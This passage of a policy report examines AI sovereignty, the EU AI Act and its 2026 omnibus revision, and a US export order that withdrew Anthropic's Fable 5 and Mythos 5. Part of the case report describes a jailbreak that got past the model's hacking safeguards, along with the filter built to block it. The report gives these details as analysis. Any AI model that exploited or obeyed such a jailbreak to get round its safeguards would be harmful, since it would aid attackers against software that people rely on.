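where p is the yearly chance of being cut off, L₀ is the loss without the capacity, L₁ is the loss with it, and K is its extra yearly cost. R is what the capacity earns even if nothing goes wrong, such as skills and bargaining power. Good substitutes make L₀ small, and then there is little to insure.

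In an invented example, a national health service relies on a foreign model and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing access, which would cost €5 billion. An open-weight model kept ready on local computers would reduce the loss to €1 billion, so it is worth up to €80 million a year. A national model as good as the foreign one would reduce the loss to €200 million, so it is worth up to €96 million a year. If the backup costs €50 million a year and the national model €2 billion, the government should buy the backup. Even if the chance of a cutoff were 20 percent, the national model would be worth only €960 million a year, less than half its cost.

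This calculation leaves R at zero, which probably undervalues both options. A supplier's government can use the threat of a cutoff without ever carrying it out, for example to make the country drop a law, but a country with a tolerable backup can refuse.

### Complete national supply chains

The most ambitious plan is for a country to make every part of the AI supply chain at home. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that this is infeasible for almost every country. Even the EU, whose members include leaders in nearly every layer of the supply chain, lacks leading computing hardware.

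Hardware is also the most expensive part of a separate AI market. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. In March 2025 TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, and those factories still need Dutch chipmaking machines. Most governments could not spend that much, and would still depend on foreign suppliers if they did.

### Several suppliers and managed interdependence

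Buying from several friendly countries is cheaper than producing more at home. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of returning integration between China and the OECD countries to its level in 2000. World GDP would fall by 4.5 percent in the long run if countries did this by producing more at home, and by up to 1.8 percent if they switched to suppliers in friendly countries. The estimate covers whole economies, and friendly suppliers are harder to find for frontier models than for ordinary goods such as furniture.

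Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence," or reducing the risks of dependence through alliances and partnerships. A government first lists what it depends on in each layer. It then picks the weaknesses it can afford to fix, finds additional suppliers and partners, and uses technical standards and public contracts to make switching easier. The health service in the example might find that all its appointment letters go through one American model. Its next contract could require a standard connection to the software, and staff could test a second model every year.

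Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and the first four also donate to its Brussels partner. These companies would lose business if governments built their own systems, which is some reason for caution, although the main conclusion fits the IMF's estimates. The greater weakness is that there is sometimes only one supplier. Hirschman's advice on diversification also implies that buying from three American developers offers no protection against the American government.

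### Open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model does offer that protection, and the download itself is usually free. In Allas's terms, it is partly a similar product and partly older technology, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. A delay of a few months hardly matters for summarizing medical records, but it could matter a great deal for finding software flaws before attackers do.

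The country still needs computers to run the model, and people who can adapt and secure it. Governments have begun to pay for both. India approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) in March 2024 for a five-year program of computing, domestic models and training. Canada set aside up to C$2 billion the same year, mainly for computing. Each sum is around one percent of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona, but the chips come from the same few companies.

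Owning a copy of a model also doesn't guarantee updates. Allas describes a similar problem with Britain's F-35 fighter jets, which the United States can't switch off remotely but could slowly make less capable by withholding software and spare parts. A model's foreign developer may likewise stop publishing new versions, and a model that nobody retrains will fall behind.

### Shared regional capacity

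In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) look for an arrangement that suits every country except the United States and China. They call these countries' position the N-2 problem, meaning that only two of the world's N countries can hope to control a complete AI supply chain, and the rest depend on one or both of them. They consider this dependence worse than depending on the dollar, because AI becomes part of how hospitals, courts and tax offices work, and replacing it takes much longer than pricing a contract in another currency.

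García-Herrero and Dutta propose combining rules with a small amount of hardware. Rules alone are weak because a supplier who dislikes them can leave. If several countries share enough computing power to keep essential services running, they can survive a cutoff and negotiate. García-Herrero and Dutta claim that this makes dependence reversible, not that it ends it.

Each member of the coalition would contribute what it does best. García-Herrero and Dutta scored seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven ways of governing AI. The EU and India did well on governance but poorly on production, while Taiwan, which has the best chip factories, did poorly on governance. They conclude that such a coalition is the only response available to these countries. That seems too strong, since a country can run an open-weight model on its own computers without joining a coalition. But a coalition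 could afford better computers, and its combined market would give it more bargaining power.

They point to EuroHPC, the EU's program of shared supercomputers, as one precedent, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories," very large data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Sharing these computers during a shortage would be harder than sharing the funding for them. If a foreign supplier withdrew its models, every member would want the computers for its own hospitals first, much as the governments that rescued Fortis each looked after their own part of the bank. The members would have to agree in advance on who gets priority, and voters in each country would have to accept that a joint body might put another country's hospitals ahead of theirs.

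## Case report: the European Union's AI Act

EU members have pooled most of their power to regulate AI but only some of their computing power. Their AI Act of 2024 tests the trilemma in two ways. Within Europe, 27 countries gave up national control over most AI rules so that they could share a single market and still have elected politicians make the law. In its dealings with the rest of the world, the EU is a democratic regulator that depends on AI made mostly by American companies, so those companies and the US government can press it to loosen its rules.

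### One law for 27 countries

In 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration to cooperate on AI. The European Commission, which has the sole right to propose most EU laws, published a draft of the Act in 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers vote, then had to approve it. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, France and Germany worried about competitiveness and got the requirements for these models weakened. Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August.

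The EU made the AI Act a regulation, a type of law that needs no national legislation to take effect. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, people can rely on a regulation directly in national courts, and it binds companies as well as governments. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU.

The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. These systems have to meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and image generators mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and most other systems face no new rules. The rules are the same in all 27 EU countries, so a Polish company can sell the same hiring tool in each of them. But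 Denmark's parliament can't add its own safety tests for AI that decides on loans, even if Danish voters want them.

National governments keep full control over military and national security uses. They decide, within the Act's limits, whether their police may use live facial recognition, and they may protect workers more strongly than the Act does.

This is global federalism on a regional scale. Danish voters still influence the rules through their minister in the Council, where other governments can outvote Denmark, and through 15 of the 720 members of Parliament. The arrangement is about as democratic as federations usually are, although enforcement and the setting of technical standards are less so.

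### Who enforces the rules

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document each one and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

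Central enforcement avoids the problem the EU had with privacy law, where much depended on Ireland's regulator. In 2026 Parliament and the Council extended central enforcement to most applications that a developer builds on its own model, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate such a system, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will.

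The drawback is that the Commission also negotiates trade agreements. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, intervened to delay a fine on Google, against the advice of the competition commissioner. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the delay did little harm. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so a trade dispute could affect its decisions too. Some members of Parliament want an independent agency to enforce the EU's technology laws.

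### Standards written by private bodies

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify a level of accuracy. The Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out such details. Their members are national standards bodies, and company experts do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Companies may prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra cost and risk.

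Some of these details are political. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified younger applicants and 6 percent of qualified older ones, a standard may in effect decide whether that gap is acceptable, although Parliament never voted on it. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard it considers inadequate, which gives the public some indirect control. Still, the people with the time and expertise to shape the text mostly work for the companies it will bind, a problem familiar to critics of the Basel Committee.

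The standards were also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies, which are two private associations, missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Their delay gave the EU a reason to postpone a law that its elected politicians had passed.

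The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. Signing the code is voluntary and creates no presumption of conformity. Chatham House reports that most major developers have accepted it, but warns that a non-binding code is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

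### What the Brussels effect needs

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect." *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes its de facto form, in which companies also sell EU-compliant products in other countries, from its de jure form, in which other governments pass similar laws.

A de facto effect needs a market that is too large for companies to abandon, rules stricter than those elsewhere, and a regulator competent enough to enforce them. It also needs customers who won't give up a product because it costs a little more or does a little less. Finally, making a separate version for other countries must cost more than selling the European version everywhere. In symbols, a developer stays in the EU if

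E > C + min(D, N)

where E is what it earns there, C is the cost of complying, D is the extra cost of keeping a second version for the rest of the world, and N is the profit it would lose by selling the European version everywhere. If it stays, it sells one version worldwide when N is smaller than D. The table shows three invented rules for a developer with E = 100 and C = 20.

| Rule | D | N | Result |
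|---|---|---|---|
| Extra documents for customers | 1 | 5 | Stays, but gives the documents only to Europeans |
| Limits on training data | 60 | 15 | Stays and sells one model worldwide |
| Costly redesign of the whole product | 90 | 95 | Withholds the product from Europe |

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected a smaller effect for credit scoring, where companies already make different products for different regions. High-risk systems were an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so even if the forecast was right, most AI products would be unaffected. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other countries, especially those with close trade ties to the EU, to copy parts of the Act.

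### The evidence on AI so far

It is too early to test the forecast about high-risk systems because those rules do not yet apply. Privacy law offers a comparison. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 popular websites from different countries. Visitors in Germany and Spain connected to about half as many trackers as visitors outside the EU. Only 28 percent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, while many others showed them mainly to Europeans. These results fit the first row of the table, since a website can easily check where a visitor is.

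*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both sides of the dispute over whether developers can separate AI versions as cheaply. Christoph argues that a developer can train one model and give Europeans fuller documentation. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so developers that sign the code will probably follow it everywhere. Iradukunda is probably right about tests for dangerous abilities, because nobody would run them only on a European copy. But several large developers had published their own safety policies before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much of this testing is due to the EU.

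*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only "faint traces" of the Act in developers' privacy documents. The French company Mistral was the only developer to cite it. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because most of the Act is about safety and documentation and has little to do with privacy notices.

Companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe, but the best-known cases involve EU laws other than the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it withheld Siri AI, and earlier when it brought another set of AI features to European iPhones about five months late. In 2024 Meta held back models that could interpret images, mainly because of uncertainty over how privacy law applied to training data. These cases show that Europe's technology laws, taken together, mean Europeans get some products late or not at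 all. But such cases also help companies that want those laws changed, so the stated reasons deserve some skepticism.

Other governments have copied the Act less than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding rules for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are working on their own laws.

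South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, as the EU's does, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). California's law on frontier models uses categories of harm with no direct European counterpart. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI." That seems right for binding laws on models, though the EU's vocabulary and its idea of sorting systems by risk have spread further.

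Even a successful Brussels effect would pose a problem for democracy. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that foreign companies' compliance with EU rules does not make those rules legitimate abroad. If a developer changes its model worldwide to satisfy the EU, Kenyans get a product shaped by a Parliament they can't vote for. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that European rules may not fit the social norms or enforcement capacity of poorer countries. But without the EU's rules, American companies, which Kenyans don't elect either, would make most of these decisions.

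### The digital omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus," a law that changes several others at once. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on March 26, 2026, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed over how to treat products already covered by EU safety laws. They reached a deal in the early hours of May 7, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

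Parliament gave its final approval on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the far-right Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise and that many French liberals and socialists abstained. The Council approved the compromise on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

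| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and loans | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
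| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Some systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules long after the delay ends. If a company starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool after the rules begin and has to comply only if it changes the design significantly.

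The omnibus also changed what some rules require. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Medium-sized companies get concessions that previously applied only to small ones, and most requirements for AI in machinery will move to a separate law.

Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission in some respects. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they judge harmless. The final law keeps the registration requirement in a simpler form. It also allows four months instead of six for marking AI-generated content, sets fixed starting dates for the high-risk rules, and adds the new bans. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen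 Problem* and says that the EU has mainly bought itself time.

### American pressure

American governments have criticized European technology law for decades. President Obama said in 2015 that it was sometimes a mask for protectionism, and the Biden administration tried to weaken European rules while seeking tighter ones at home. As Velliet documents, the second Trump administration added threats. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. In December the State Department barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners against online disinformation and hate from entering the United States.

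The administration also benefits from pressure by industries outside technology. When French legislators tried to raise a tax on large digital companies in 2025, French wine and spirits producers campaigned against the increase because they expected American tariffs on their exports, and France dropped it. Retaliation in the beef dispute was meant to put Roquefort makers in the same position, but in 2025 the threat of tariffs was enough, and no arbitrator limited their size.

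The EU made some concessions. It delayed fines on Apple and Meta in early 2025, just before trade talks, and in August it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers." But it still fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million in April, fined Google in September, and fined the social network X €120 million in December. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* notes that the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services the day before it proposed the omnibus. American officials made clear they wouldn't cut tariffs on European steel and aluminum unless the EU eased its rules. Šefčovič replied that the rules were "democratically adopted," according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

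### Why did the EU revise the Act?

The missing standards are the official reason, and they explain the delay well. Without them, companies would have had to comply by August 2026 with requirements whose details nobody had settled. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise the companies. But the missing standards don't explain the concessions to medium-sized companies or the weaker duty to train staff.

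Industry lobbying explains more of the content. In July 2025 the heads of some 50 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a pause. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, records that the technology association CCIA Europe asked for fixed deadlines of December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, the dates in the final law. The Commission had already proposed the same dates as the latest possible ones, so the match may not reflect CCIA's influence. CCIA also asked for a year to start marking AI-generated content and got four months. Consumer and civil rights groups opposed much of the omnibus and won back part of the registration duty.

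European governments had their own worries about growth. In an influential 2024 report, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that heavy regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs. France and Germany had already fought stricter rules on general-purpose models before Trump returned to office, and in October 2025 the EU's national leaders asked the Commission for ambitious simplification of digital rules. The direct savings from the omnibus are small. The Commission estimates them at up to €429.5 million a year, or about €1 per EU resident, and more than half comes from weakening the duty to train staff. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, so the case for the omnibus rests mostly on the hope that simpler rules will encourage innovation.

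American pressure probably mattered, but less than the other causes. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that a senior EU official said in November 2025 that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) reports a statement from the same week, not necessarily contradicting the official's, in which a Commission spokesman said that the concerns came from industry and member states and that other countries do not decide EU law.

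The content of the omnibus is more informative. The omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, and gave the AI Office more power over their products. The American campaign also focused mostly on censorship and free speech, which concern the EU's law on online platforms more than the AI Act. According to Velliet, more than 60 percent of American officials' posts on X against European digital rules raised these issues. Velliet finds it hard to separate American influence from Europe's own priorities, and the public record does not settle the question.

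### Canada under the same pressure

The causes are easier to tell apart in Canada. On June 27, 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax. Canadians had not voted in those two days, and the government had no new evidence that the tax was a bad idea. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament two weeks before Trump took office. American pressure can't have caused that, although it may make a new bill less attractive.

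About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with only about a fifth of the EU's, which helps explain why Canada gave in so quickly. Other governments have also been cautious. Velliet reports that the United Kingdom delayed an AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that at least seven countries promised the United States not to tax digital services. The EU can resist for longer because its members negotiate together. They have therefore gained effective sovereignty over technology law by giving up some formal sovereignty.

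### A straitjacket or a change of mind?

The omnibus is an example of the golden straitjacket if European governments still wanted the rules but worried about growth because developers and investors might go elsewhere. If they had instead decided that the rules did more harm than good, they would have changed their minds in a closed economy too. American tariff threats are a separate matter, closer to the trade power that Hirschman described.

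The EU looks like it changed its mind about the duty to train staff, since weakening it mostly saves money for ordinary European companies that wouldn't relocate anyway. The reason for the delay is less clear. Draghi's argument compares the EU with other blocs, so it would be weaker if the United States had equally strict rules. In the survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Germans clearly preferred safety to innovation, which suggests that some voters would have kept the original rules, though nobody asked them about a 16-month delay when the standards didn't exist yet.

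Records of the Commission's talks with American officials would help researchers detect coercion. If drafts changed soon after those talks, in ways that neither European companies nor governments had asked for, that would point to coercion. To detect the straitjacket, researchers could ask members of Parliament how they would have voted if the United States had passed the same rules. If the EU tightened the Act again after other large markets adopted similar laws, that would also suggest a straitjacket.

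The next deadline, December 2027, will be a simpler test of the official explanation that the high-risk rules were delayed because the standards were not ready. If the standards are ready by then and the rules take effect, that explanation will look largely correct. If the EU postpones the rules again even though the standards are ready, it will need another explanation.

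## Case report: American and Chinese control over AI exports

American pressure on the EU over its technology laws had mixed results over many years, but the US government cut Europeans off from two leading AI models in less than a day. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, to keep all foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The order is the clearest case so far of a home state withdrawing a hosted model from the rest of the world.

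### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations that use it to defend software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

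On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The government sent a formal letter before 5:30, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

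In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online, so a Polish hospital still using one would have been unaffected, but a hospital that had just switched to Fable 5 would have had to switch back.

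The government had two reasons for the order, and neither fits it very well. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Officials also told Anthropic about the jailbreak. An American criminal could use the jailbreak too, so it would justify repairing or withdrawing the model for everybody. Fear of Chinese or Russian spies would justify barring particular foreigners, but Anthropic was already blocking adversary countries, and the order also covered all Canadians and Danes.

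Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known ones. Anthropic added that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

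Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders can't properly weigh the government's case.

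On June 26 the US government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organizations. Foreign defenders of hospitals and power grids had to wait for Anthropic and the government to agree on their access.

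### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It normally publishes a list of items that need a license, but it can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. It had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

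It was also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. The weights of a hosted model stay on the server even when the user is abroad, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers other legal grounds for control and finds that the most obvious one, the AI Diffusion Rule, is no longer available. The rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

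In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked for the legal and factual basis for the order. They asked what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had skipped the public notice required by statute before naming an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

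Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before a court could rule on these arguments. Even a strong legal case would have done little for its foreign customers, because the letter threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties," and few companies would keep a model running for them under that threat.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, under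 American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which could then hardly do business abroad.

A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had used its internet companies much more to watch people than to cut them off, partly because it lacked such powers. In June 2026 the US government tried to fill that gap by using an export law written for other purposes. Hosted AI can also be used to watch people. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and under the CLOUD Act an American court could order the company to hand over data stored in Europe.

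Hirschman's account of trade power is about how much two countries need each other's business. Farrell and Newman add that a country's position in the network matters. A German company that rented Fable 5 through a data center in Frankfurt, with no direct dealings with Anthropic, would still have lost the model. Amazon's cloud division had to revoke access for "all users in all regions," according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

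Rodrik's trilemma treats nation-states alike, so deep integration should reduce the sovereignty of each. In this case the United States lost almost none. The American government allowed access to Fable 5 abroad on Tuesday and withdrew it on Friday. Germany and Kenya kept the full legal right to regulate the model, but it was unavailable there for nearly three weeks. In Palley's terms, they kept their formal sovereignty but lost some of their effective sovereignty. The mechanism was also the reverse of the golden straitjacket, in which governments give way because companies might leave. Anthropic wanted to stay and its customers wanted to buy, but a foreign government stopped them.

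American users also lost access to Fable 5, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted after the order that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If developers build such checks, the next order could spare Americans, and the government would have less reason to settle quickly.

### How other governments reacted

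The European Commission responded mildly at first. A spokesperson told Euronews that the new models offered significant benefits but raised serious cybersecurity concerns. On June 15 the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU then had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic, and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not access the models either.

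National politicians were angrier. The French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French far-right leader Jordan Bardella and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders all called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that week. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order there. The EU and British industry announced plans for more AI of their own, which would face the costs described earlier.

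Allied complaints may have helped end the controls, but the public evidence is stronger for the role of Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the American government. No ally is known to have retaliated, so the episode does not show what would happen if one did. The EU, for example, could have threatened other American companies, but it would have risked a wider trade war in which it could lose more than access to two models.

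One cutoff proves that the United States can cut off its allies quickly and without a new law, but it gives hardly any information about how often to expect another. If such orders come at random, at a steady rate, and this was the only one in the four years since ChatGPT's launch, the standard 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one cutoff in about 160 years to more than one a year. In the earlier example of the health service, the €50 million backup pays for itself if the chance of a cutoff is above 1.25 percent a year, or one in 80 years. The interval includes rates above and below that threshold, so it doesn't show whether the backup is worth buying. The example also assumed a much worse loss than a few weeks without the newest model.

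The case may also have had more to do with a quarrel between Anthropic and the government than with AI policy. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated the order. What happened to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that dislike was at most part of the reason.

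### How democratic was the American decision?

Americans had more say over the letter than anyone in Poland did, because they elected the president whose commerce secretary signed it. But Rodrik's definition of democratic politics also requires institutions that respond to organized groups, and people can hardly organize around a rule they are not allowed to read.

Ten days before the order, the president had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Order 14409 also states that the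 part describing this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. He makes the case briefly in the legal publication Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*) and at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Apart from the Anthropic order, his main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. OpenAI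 had agreed to all this, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Officials have said much the same. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

Conner seems right that the framework has the effect of licensing, though there are reasons not to call it that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as voluntary and warns that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and no developer is known to have been punished simply for declining. A real licensing system would be better for developers in one respect, because applicants can read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic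 had told the government several times about Fable's release and had tested the safeguards with government involvement, but neither step protected the company three days after the launch.

The government reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the test classified and publishing a simpler threshold, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers at least know when to expect a review.

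For other countries, the most important of Conner's open questions is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the model launched. If the framework forbids such sharing, host states would lose their main chance to examine an American model before their citizens use it. The EU would still have its own powers. RUSI points out that the AI Act, a published law, specifies when the AI Office may demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models.

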